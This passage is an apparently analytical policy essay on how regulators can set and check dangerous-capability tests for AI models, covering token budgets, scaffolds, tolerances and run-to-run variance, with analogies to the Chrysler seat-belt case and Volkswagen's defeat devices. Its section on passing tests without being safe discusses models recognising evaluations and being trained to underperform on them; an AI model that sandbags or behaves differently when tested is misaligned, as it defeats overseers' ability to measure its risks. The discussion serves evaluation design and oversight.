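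Chrysler repeated the government's test in August and got similar results, so nobody disputed the measurement. Chrysler argued that failing this version of the test didn't matter because it had passed a different, permissible version.

NHTSA admitted in December 1995 that neither the standard nor its own laboratory procedures specified where to put the block. It relied on a 1991 notice, under which a car must generally pass at every setting of any test condition the standard leaves open. By the time the case was in court, the agency held that the cars had to pass with the block anywhere from 2 to 6.5 inches from the seat back. Those distances came from a different rule, Standard 208, and matched belt lengths that would fit anyone from an average-sized six-year-old to a very large man.

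The trial court found that Chrysler had taken reasonable care and couldn't have known about this range, but ordered the recall anyway. The appeals court reversed the order. A company acting in good faith, it held, must be able to identify the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty", and Chrysler couldn't have done so for several reasons:

- The 1991 notice never mentioned the block, and was too general to send anyone to Standard 208.
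- NHTSA's own diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back.
- NHTSA had itself run the test that way in the past.
- The government's test of the Cirrus didn't fully match the range NHTSA was now defending. The belt length fitted, but the height and angle of the block did not.

To satisfy the agency, the court wrote, Chrysler would have needed "extraordinary intuition" or "the aid of a psychic".

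The government had also argued that fair notice was required only for punishments, and that a recall wasn't one. The court rejected this because a recall costs a company a lot of money and so takes its property, as a fine does. At least in this court, then, a recall for breaking a standard requires fair notice too, which complicates the idea that a regulator can order repairs based on a re-test and consider fault only when imposing fines.

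But the judges stressed that NHTSA had never called the cars unsafe. The agency has a separate power to recall cars with a safety defect, which it hadn't used. The Commission's power to act on a serious systemic risk is closer to that defect power, since it depends on the danger and not on whether anyone broke a testing rule.

### How far the seat-belt case helps

The token budget in the invented dispute is a lot like the position of the block in *Chrysler*. If a rule required the cyber suite but gave no budget, and the regulator then failed the model at 50 million tokens, a developer's lawyer in an American court would cite that case. The lawyer would also look for something like NHTSA's diagram. One candidate is UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which mentions that the institute's earlier estimates of progress in cyber capabilities used a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per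 task. UK AISI isn't a regulator, so this would be weaker than evidence of the regulator's own practice, but it would show that a serious government evaluator had recently thought that budget reasonable.

But the case doesn't establish that a regulator may use only one fixed test. The court objected to the lack of warning and said NHTSA should have included the range of positions in Standard 210, or at least referred to it there, so a published range would have been enough. A rule that held developers responsible for any result obtained with up to 50 million tokens would also give fair notice, even though the regulator could choose any budget within that range. The EPA took this approach when it required cars to pass at every physically adjustable engine setting, and it announced the rule well in advance.

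American law was also less settled than the opinion suggests. Ringgenberg (1999), in a New York University Law Review comment, describes two conflicting lines of cases in the same court. The older line lets agencies apply a new reading of a rule to past conduct if the public interest is important enough, while the newer one, typified by *Chrysler*, protects companies that had no fair warning. In a case about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, a court might find the public interest quite important. EU law, which governs the only regulator that can demand a re-test, also requires less precision than "ascertainable certainty".

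Relying on notice is also a problem in practice because both sides can benefit from a vague rule. The developer has little reason to ask the regulator what the rule means if an answer would presumably end its defence, and a regulator that wants to keep its options open has just as good a reason not to explain it. Publishing the protocol clarifies the rule without waiting for either of them to raise the question.

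### Passing the test without being safe

The main objection to a fixed test is that companies learn to pass it. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) apply Goodhart's observation from monetary policy that people optimise for a metric instead of the goal behind it. They think AI makes this problem especially hard to avoid, partly because frontier models can detect that someone is evaluating them and for what purpose.

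Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road. In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University drove two of the cars with portable measuring equipment, and in 2014 they reported nitrogen oxide emissions many times the legal limit. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA said emissions were up to 40 times the limit.

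A regulator that only repeated the official test would have got the same result as Volkswagen. The cars broke the law because American rules separately banned "defeat devices". A fixed AI protocol would need a similar ban on training a model to do badly on the test, or to behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. To enforce that ban, somebody has to test the model in ways the protocol doesn't describe. So even strict supporters of a fixed protocol need some re-tests that go beyond it, and have to accept the results as evidence.

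The EU responded by requiring new types of car, from September 2017, to pass a test in ordinary traffic with measuring equipment on board. The rules set limits on the mix of town, country and motorway driving, trip length, temperature, altitude and how aggressively the driver accelerates. The tester can choose any route within those limits, so the test is much harder to recognise, but the manufacturer still knows what its cars must be able to do.

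A protocol for AI could copy this by publishing the types and difficulty of the tasks and keeping the tasks themselves secret. The developer could run one set of tasks and the regulator another from the same pool. The tolerance would then have to allow for differences between the two sets as well as for chance. The sets would also need replacing, because a task that a developer has seen may end up in the next model's training data.

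### Who decides the tolerance

Road tests are less exact than laboratory tests, so the Commission published a tolerance, called a conformity factor. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre. On the road, the Commission at first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, to give manufacturers time to adapt. It later lowered the factor to 1.5, or 120 milligrams, a margin meant to cover measurement error in the portable equipment.

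Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in *Ville de Paris and Others v Commission* (2018) the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had in effect loosened a limit that only the Parliament and the Council could change. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in January 2022, ruling that the cities had no right to bring the case, so it never decided whether the Commission had the power to set the factors.

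The same argument could come up over AI. An eight-point tolerance that covers the spread between repeated runs allows for measurement error. If the regulator widened it to twenty points because developers complained that eight was too hard to meet, the regulator would be deciding how much under-reporting to forgive, and someone might question whether the AI Act lets the Commission do that. The regulator would be wise to publish the two allowances separately. The allowance for measurement error should shrink as tests improve, and the allowance for leniency should have an end date.

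Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that create and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting its evaluations. A regulator will need these companies' help to write the tasks, since few other people know how to test the models, but a developer has an interest in a low budget and a clumsy scaffold.

### What exists for AI so far

No published protocol yet fixes all seven items on the list above for a dangerous-capability test. Different bodies have worked on different parts of such a protocol and have made the most progress on how to run a test and keep records.

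The International Network's July 2026 guide defines a protocol as the full set of procedures carried out during an evaluation. It distinguishes between getting answers from a model and scoring them. Scoring should always be the same across the models being compared, but how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. This is a problem for a single legal test, because a scaffold that is fixed for everyone will favour some developers' models and hide the abilities of others.

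The guide also asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. With those records, a regulator could repeat a developer's test properly. The guide describes preregistration as best practice, which here means getting the experiments reviewed and approved before anyone starts setting up the model. Preregistration would stop a developer from picking the lowest of five scores, but the developer could still preregister a weak test.

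Much of the invented dispute, though, is outside the guide's scope. The guide does not cover tests of agents (models that use tools and work through many steps), tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agent tests. The cyber suite tests agents, and the disagreement over the 55% is about interpretation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance.

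NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers agent systems. Its voluntary practices deal with choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network was still citing the draft in July. NIST's final report on statistics, announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, should help anyone setting a tolerance. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's August draft of another framework helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That may well be good advice for a company choosing software, but it is the opposite of what a common legal test requires.

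There are more options for tasks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that came out of a partnership with CAISSI and is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from a model. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes it as voluntary and still small, and NIST warns against reading too much into the early results. Still, the programme shows that a government body can hold the tasks and let developers submit their models, which is roughly what secret tasks would require.

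A third kind of test, which measures "uplift", may come closer to what matters under the law. Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it, and a capability threshold often amounts to a claim about it. In November, CAISSI asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, with a deadline of February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But a test with human participants is expensive, and a regulator can't repeat it with the same people once they have learned the task.

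The White House's testing framework is the most official American test, but it gives developers the least notice. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework in August without disclosing the document or the metrics. The group Protect Democracy sued to get it. In September the government released 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says revealed the framework only "very partly". A secret framework can still be fixed in advance, but nobody can violate this one because it is voluntary. If Congress made it binding, developers who hadn't seen it could use the seat-belt argument.

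### Finding the budget instead of fixing it

The token budget is probably the hardest number to publish, because it goes out of date quickly. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test whose budget was roughly adequate for last year's models will underestimate this year's by a wider margin. The right budget also depends on the task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model UK AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget.

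UK AISI is therefore working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets". It wants to check whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows. If the model is still solving harder tasks when the test ends, the score doesn't show whether the model is weak or the test stopped too early. The institute lists this as work in progress and hasn't published a set of numbers.

A legislature may never have published token budgets to copy, since nobody knows where a new model's score will level off until somebody has run the model. But a rule could fix the method for finding the budget. For example, it could require developers to keep doubling the budget, up to 80 million tokens, until a doubling adds less than three points to the score.

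Suppose the developer in the invented dispute had followed that rule and scored 20% at 2.5 million tokens, 27% at 5 million, 35% at 10 million and 43% at 20 million. Its results would have crossed the 40% threshold before release. If the scores had instead been 20%, 26%, 30% and 31%, it could justifiably have stopped at 20 million. The developer wouldn't need a separate run for each budget. It could run every attempt with the largest budget and record how many tokens each had used when it succeeded, provided the model's behaviour doesn't depend on being told its limit. At the earlier price of $3 per million tokens, 355 attempts at 80 million tokens would cost at most about $85,000.

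This still counts as a test fixed in advance for the purpose of fair notice, and it goes out of date more slowly than a set number. It also has weaknesses. A model's score can stay flat for two doublings and then rise as the model starts to solve a harder group of tasks, and a developer that wants a low score can choose a scaffold that makes the score level off early.

### The missing European standard

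The EU would seem a natural place for a published test, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act already mentions standardised protocols. Article 40, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, tells the Commission to request standards from the European standards bodies without undue delay, for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems such as software for hiring or medical devices. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* reports that the request those bodies are working on concerns the high-risk rules, and that the drafting is behind schedule.

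The two bodies in charge, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to publish the key standards by the end of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* records that they adopted one of the first, on quality management, on July 12. That standard deals with how a company organises and documents its work, so it won't settle whether 2.5 million tokens was enough.

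For general-purpose models, the wait will be much longer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission had decided to try out the Code of Practice before starting on standards, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. He added that technical progress might have made the standards less relevant by then.

Given this delay, the view that only a test fixed in advance can show a violation implies, taken literally, that the AI Office can't prove inadequate testing by any developer for several years, however careless the developer was. That can't be right for a company that ran no cyber tests at all, since even without a published budget, everyone had notice that zero was too low. The view is much more plausible for close cases, where two competent teams could disagree about what the law required.

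### A floor, and a duty to go further

One compromise is to publish a minimum test and keep a general duty to do more when there is reason to. A developer that skips the minimum test is in breach, with no need to argue about the state of the art. A developer that runs it can still be in breach if it ignored signs that the model could do better than the test showed. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for having both parts: fixed benchmarks often fail to measure what people think they measure, while case-by-case testing rarely scales.

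If regulators and courts treat passing the minimum required test as good evidence of care, there is a risk that developers will run only that test. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care but not proof, and an AI rule could include the same principle explicitly.

Above the floor, the original dispute returns. Suppose the floor is 2.5 million tokens, and the developer runs the test correctly at that level and gets 20%. The regulator then gets its 55% and says the general duty required more than the floor. The developer replies that it followed the published rule. This is much the same argument as before, though the developer may have a slightly better case than it would without a floor, because it can point to an official number.

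A well-written floor would narrow the dispute, though. If it included the helpful-only variant, the two sides wouldn't have to argue about refusals. If it included a rule for doubling the token budget, they could settle most of their disagreement about tokens by checking the developer's records. The regulator would repeat the floor test first, so both sides would know early whether they were testing the same model.

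The main remaining problem is the scaffold. A tester can increase the token budget until the score levels off, but nobody has an equivalent method for scaffolds, and the next one might add nothing or twenty points. A regulator could name a reference scaffold and replace it every six months, with each new version applying only to models released after some notice period. It could also require the developer to test with the best scaffold it uses in its own products. A developer that tested with both in January would have a good defence if a new public scaffold revealed in September something it had missed. If it had left a much better in-house scaffold out of the test, having met the regulator's minimum wouldn't help it much.

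## How much more capability more effort brings out

A developer that has run the official minimum test has to decide whether a bigger one is worthwhile. The best guide is how quickly the model's score was rising when the test stopped. The developer in the invented dispute had good reason to expect a score near 55% if ten times the tokens would typically add twenty points, but little reason if they would typically add only one.

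### Reading an effort curve

An effort curve plots a model's score against the effort spent, usually measured in tokens per attempt. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the budget by ten.

As mentioned earlier, testers can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs. If attempt i first succeeded after κᵢ tokens, McFadyen and colleagues define the curve at budget t as:

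S(t) = the share of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t

Suppose a model makes five attempts, each with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and three succeed, after 400,000, 1.1 million and 2.2 million tokens. Its success rate is then 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 2 million and 60% with 2.5 million. A developer can work this out from logs it already has, so it has little excuse for not knowing how its model's success rate changes with budget, up to the limit it tested.

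The right-hand end matters most. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep it is by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (S(full budget) − S(half budget)) / log₁₀ 2

The value g is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if the curve kept rising at the same rate. They describe growth of less than one point per tenfold increase as weak. A model that scores 14% at 1.25 million tokens and 20% at 2.5 million has a g of 6/0.301, or about 20, so its score was still rising steeply when the test stopped.

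A curve that flattens at the end is harder to interpret. The model may have reached its limit, or it may have solved nearly every task in the suite. The scaffold may also have ended attempts for another reason, such as a time or step limit, in which case extra tokens couldn't have helped.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, reports that a model tends to go from failing a task to solving it within a fairly narrow range of budgets. The score on a whole suite rises smoothly because these ranges are spread out across tasks. If a suite has few tasks of middling difficulty, its score could therefore level off and then rise again, and a simple rule that stops testing when the score levels off would stop too early.

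### Five benchmarks outside cybersecurity

In a June 2026 study for UK AISI, McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also used earlier results from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold. When the history of an attempt got too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's summary of it. The model could submit an answer up to 999 times, but an attempt ended early if the model kept giving the same one.

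Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each submission was correct, while in the other five it showed only that the answer had been saved.

The table compares each benchmark's usual published budget with the largest budget in the study. The last column shows the average gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

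| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
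| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows why the last column is useful. All six models were still improving when the test stopped, and the gain was only 1.3 points because the budget rose by only about a third. On SWE-Bench Pro the curve had nearly levelled off by the end, and on HealthBench it had done so long before.

The averages hide large differences between models, especially on FrontierMath, where the study used only 12 problems. The two oldest models levelled off early there, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

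Whether the curve is flat also depends on how the tester spends the tokens. On HealthBench, one long attempt gained almost nothing from a larger token budget. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten shorter attempts and counted the best, the success rate on a pass/fail version of the benchmark rose from 50% to 78%. A developer could therefore accurately report a plateau for single attempts and still miss what an attacker would get by making ten.

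Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Whether a regulator should give such feedback depends on what an attacker would know. Someone breaking into a server can usually tell whether the attack worked, so feedback is realistic in a hacking test. Someone trying to make a pathogen can't easily check a recipe before using it, so a score that relied on instant feedback could overstate how much the model would help them.

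In the study, about 39% of the failed TerminalBench attempts with feedback had used up their token budget. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the attempts without a solution had instead stopped because the model kept repeating itself.

Testers would struggle to defend a token budget by pointing to common practice, because many don't publish theirs. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

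### Hacking tasks

Hacking tasks are among those where extra tokens help most. On UK AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI's March 2026 post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers tests run with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

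In the post's example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, enough to move many models past a capability threshold.

UK AISI later expressed the same effect as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. At 80% reliability, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models at the time, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

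Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, UK AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for safety, because a serious attack on a company takes many hours.

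UK AISI's test network "The Last Ones" is closer to such an attack. The model must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers to steal data from a simulated company, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A developer that tested either model on this network with 2.5 million tokens would have seen all ten attempts fail.

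But the time a task takes a person only loosely predicts how many tokens a model needs. The same post reports that Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, though each would take an expert eight hours or more. If a regulator got a higher score from a comparable model on these tasks, something other than a larger token budget would have to explain it.

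There is also some evidence of flat curves in hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a January 2026 paper on a joint testing exercise, found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought one model only negligible improvement on the Cybench exercises. That doesn't rule out a rise at 50 million. UK AISI's March post offers a possible explanation for the difference: until late 2025, many models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly led to longer failed attempts.

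Some reported gains probably come partly from retrying failed tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of another set of hacking tests, gives GPT-5.3 Codex a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 50% reliability, which rose to 10.5 hours when testers re-ran its failures with 10 million tokens. If they re-ran only the failures, the model kept its lucky successes and got another try at its unlucky failures, so its horizon would have risen somewhat even with the original token budget. A regulator should re-run the whole suite, or at least a random sample of it.

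### What the larger runs cost

The invented dispute assumed a price of $3 per million tokens, so an attempt at 50 million tokens cost $150. With a 50-million-token limit, UK AISI actually paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Many attempts end before they reach the limit, and providers often charge less when a model rereads recent text, which makes up most of its input in a scaffold.

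At $10 each, five attempts at 71 tasks would cost $3,550 instead of the $53,000 estimated earlier.

Longer attacks cost more, but not dramatically more. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that got as far as Opus 4.5, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

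These prices strengthen the earlier argument that criminals could afford the regulator's budget.

Testers can choose a budget using the cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed. They calculate it for several budgets by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, then falls, and eventually rises again as the model spends tokens on attempts that won't succeed. UK AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest.

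That is a good way to find the budget that gives an attacker the most successes for the money, but that budget isn't necessarily a good place to stop a safety test. Although each additional success beyond it costs more than the average so far, an attacker who expects to steal $1 million won't mind paying $200 instead of $20.

### Better scaffolds

A better scaffold can raise a score without a larger token budget. The best-known early example is Project Naptime, which Google security researchers Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand presented in June 2024. It gave a model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python programs and a tool for reporting its results. According to Security Boulevard's *Google’s Project Naptime Aims for AI-Based Vulnerability Research* (2024), these tools imitate how a human researcher looks for security flaws.

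Glazunov and Brand (2024) then ran Meta's CyberSecEval2 benchmark. The top score on its buffer overflow tests, which involve making a program write past the end of a block of memory, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On a harder set of memory tests, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Anyone relying on the original scores would have thought models could barely do these tasks.

Even so, Glazunov and Brand thought that tools like Naptime needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that by early October 2024, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. If the people who built the scaffold didn't expect it to be useful so soon, a regulator should be slow to say that a developer ought to have foreseen such a result.

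More recent measurements vary a lot. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, comparing four ways of spending the same number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the success rate was 60% when the model reasoned at length before answering, 80% when it wrote several answers and kept the best, and 58% when it worked in a loop, acting on feedback. With 5,000 tokens, the rates were 73%, 78% and 93%, so the loop went from worst to best of these three. The fourth method, in which one copy of the model proposes and another reviews, followed much the same pattern as the loop.

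A developer that compared scaffolds at a small budget could therefore choose the wrong one in good faith. It could also conclude that extra tokens don't help, because the scaffold it picked can't use them. With only 15 tasks, each task counts for almost seven points, but the loop's 35-point gain is too large to dismiss for that reason.

METR (2026) found that the choice of scaffold made almost no difference when all the scaffolds were reasonably good. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding products that their developers had built around their own models, and compared them with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Neither product was significantly better. One of METR's scaffolds is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR resampled its data many times to see how stable the result was, Claude Code beat this loop in 50.7% of the samples.

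METR also worried that 8 million tokens might be too few for Claude Code, so it tried 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed. Yet Opus 4.5 was one of the ten models still improving at 50 million tokens on UK AISI's hacking exercises. A developer that found a plateau on software tasks couldn't safely assume the same for hacking.

The few measurements here suggest that models gain most from getting something basic they lacked, such as a debugger or a chance to act on feedback, while two competent scaffolds may differ little. If that holds more generally, it could help either side in the invented dispute, depending on which scaffold the developer used. A developer that tested with an ordinary modern scaffold could argue that it had no reason to expect another 20 points from a better one. A developer whose scaffold couldn't run code would have left out a feature that security researchers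 were already using in 2024.

### Further training

There is much less evidence on how much further training raises a score. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective, but would not necessarily withstand further training. So a low score on such a model may not last once somebody has the weights and can train it further.

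This result concerns biology, so it doesn't help much in estimating how many points training would add on a hacking suite. Attackers also usually can't retrain a closed model, so a score a regulator gets by training one may fall outside the set P.

### When stopping was careless

Hand's formula, applied to one step of the budget, gives a simple test of whether a developer stopped too early. The developer should have run the next tenfold budget if:

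cost of the larger run < chance that it reveals a problem × harm avoided by finding it

The effort curve also gives a rough estimate of the chance. A developer can take its score at half the budget from its logs, calculate g, and project its score at ten times the budget.

In the invented dispute, the developer stopped at 2.5 million tokens with a score of 20%, and the threshold was 40%. Its logs might have shown any of these:

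| Score at 1.25 million tokens | Score at 2.5 million tokens | Points per tenfold increase | Projected score at 25 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20% | 20 | 40% |
| 18% | 20% | 7 | 27% |
| 19.7% | 20% | 1 | 21% |

At $3 per million tokens, which is probably an overestimate, running the whole suite at 25 million tokens would have cost up to $27,000. If finding the problem would avoid $10 million of harm, the run would have been worth it if it had more than about a 0.27% chance of taking the score over the threshold.

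The score projected from the first set of logs is right at the threshold, so the chance of reaching it was perhaps one in two. A developer that stopped there passed up a $27,000 test that was worth millions by its own figures. At the regulator's 50 million tokens, the same rate of improvement would give 46%, so the developer could have predicted a dangerous score without knowing the regulator's methods. The remaining nine points of the regulator's score would need another explanation.

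With the last set of logs, the developer has a much better defence. Its curve had flattened to a gain of one point per tenfold increase in tokens, so more tokens alone would not realistically have taken the model to 40%.

The test is strict even then, because 0.27% is a very small chance. Curves can rise again after a flat stretch, and few developers could be 99.7% sure that theirs wouldn't. A developer could check without running the whole suite by re-running 30 randomly chosen failures, each from a different task, at 25 million tokens, for at most $2,250.

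To get from 20% to 40%, a quarter of the failed attempts would have to succeed with the larger budget. If a quarter would, the chance of all 30 re-runs still failing is 0.75³⁰, or about one in 5,600. So for a couple of thousand dollars, the developer could nearly rule out a jump to the threshold with that scaffold and have a record to show the regulator. A flat curve is decent evidence of care on its own, and 30 failed re-runs would make it good evidence. Without the re-runs, a regulator could fairly ask why the developer skipped such a cheap check.

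The projections are rough. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that gains eventually shrink. At the largest budgets, each system gained less from another tenfold increase than it would have from fresh attempts. Extending a straight line from a steep part of the curve can therefore overestimate the gains from a larger budget. That doesn't excuse the developer for not running a larger test, because the projection only has to show that the test was worth running, and the test itself would show whether the projection was right.

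Short runs can't completely replace long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using only 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full test took five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. A developer could use short runs to decide where to test further, but it shouldn't use them to declare a model safe.

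The duty to search harder still has a limit. At the prices assumed here, going from 250 million tokens to 2.5 billion would cost about $2.7 million, which would be justified only if it had at least a 27% chance of revealing the problem. A developer that stopped at 250 million tokens, with a score of 25% that was barely rising, would have a strong defence even if a regulator later used 2.5 billion tokens and got 55%.

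In a July review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) describes a similar practice of reporting the score at a "practical plateau", where the curve is flat enough. METR points out that a model whose score keeps rising has no such plateau. The cost test still gives an answer for such a model, because each tenfold step costs ten times as much as the last for about the same gain.

### Budgets that go out of date

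Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, especially in hacking. On UK AISI's hacking suite, the rank correlation between a model's release date and its rate of gain from extra tokens was 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.6 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

The extra points come mostly from harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks that older ones never solved, and solved them more consistently, while their token savings were less regular. However, UK AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

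Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found diminishing returns to additional tokens on a different set of benchmarks, in models from every half-year period. The gain per token showed no consistent trend from older to newer models, but the token budget at which scores peaked generally grew. An old budget can therefore stop newer models further and further below their best scores, even if the gain per token doesn't rise.

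The date of the developer's test therefore matters. If the developer had checked in early 2025 that its models' performance levelled off before 2.5 million tokens, that budget was sensible for those models. UK AISI and Irregular saw the change in frontier models from November 2025 and published their results in March 2026. From then on, a developer testing hacking ability at 2.5 million tokens had a public warning that this might be too little, and could have used its own logs to confirm it.

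The developer could still reply that UK AISI used 2.5 million tokens, as the argument from the seat-belt case would suggest. But in May 2026 UK AISI explained that it kept this limit to make results comparable over time, and that the limit "understates what frontier models can do". A developer deciding whether one new model is safe to release doesn't need that comparison, and after May it could no longer cite UK AISI's practice as evidence that 2.5 million tokens was enough.

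A regulator should also use the prices that applied when the developer tested. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year. Much of that fall comes from new models that do the same work more cheaply, so the developer's own model didn't necessarily become 73 times cheaper to test. But a regulator that paid $3,550 for its re-test shouldn't assume that the developer could have bought the same test for that price eight months earlier.

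## Whether the difference could be chance

If the regulator repeated the developer's test with the same budget, scaffold and model version, it would probably still get a slightly different score. So before the two sides argue about what caused a gap, they need to know how much scores vary by chance. Chance can easily explain why one tester saw a model complete a hard task and another didn't, but it can't plausibly explain the 35-point gap in the invented dispute if both sides averaged five attempts at each of the 71 tasks.

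### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model calculates a probability for each token that could come next, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

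In practice it often doesn't, because computers round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a computer adds 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If it adds 0.1 and 10²⁰ first, rounding removes the 0.1 and the total is 0. If it adds the two huge numbers first, the total is 0.1.

The order changes because companies process many customers' requests together, in batches. The size of the batch affects how the chips divide up their sums, so a busy server can calculate slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. This usually makes no difference to the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is more probable.

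*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports how much one model's answers varied when the same prompt was repeated. The company asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

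The company then rewrote the parts of the software that add numbers so that they added them in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the fix, and 42 seconds after the company improved one part of it.

Researchers have since greatly reduced how much the fix slows a model down. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that one popular serving program lost up to 56% of its speed in its repeatable mode. By November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had described a method in *Detent* that took only 4% to 17% longer per token than normal service. They also found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

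The repeatable modes don't always work, though. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in two widely used serving programs. With one small model, every set-up they tried still produced slightly different numbers under some conditions. They then built their own system, which passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

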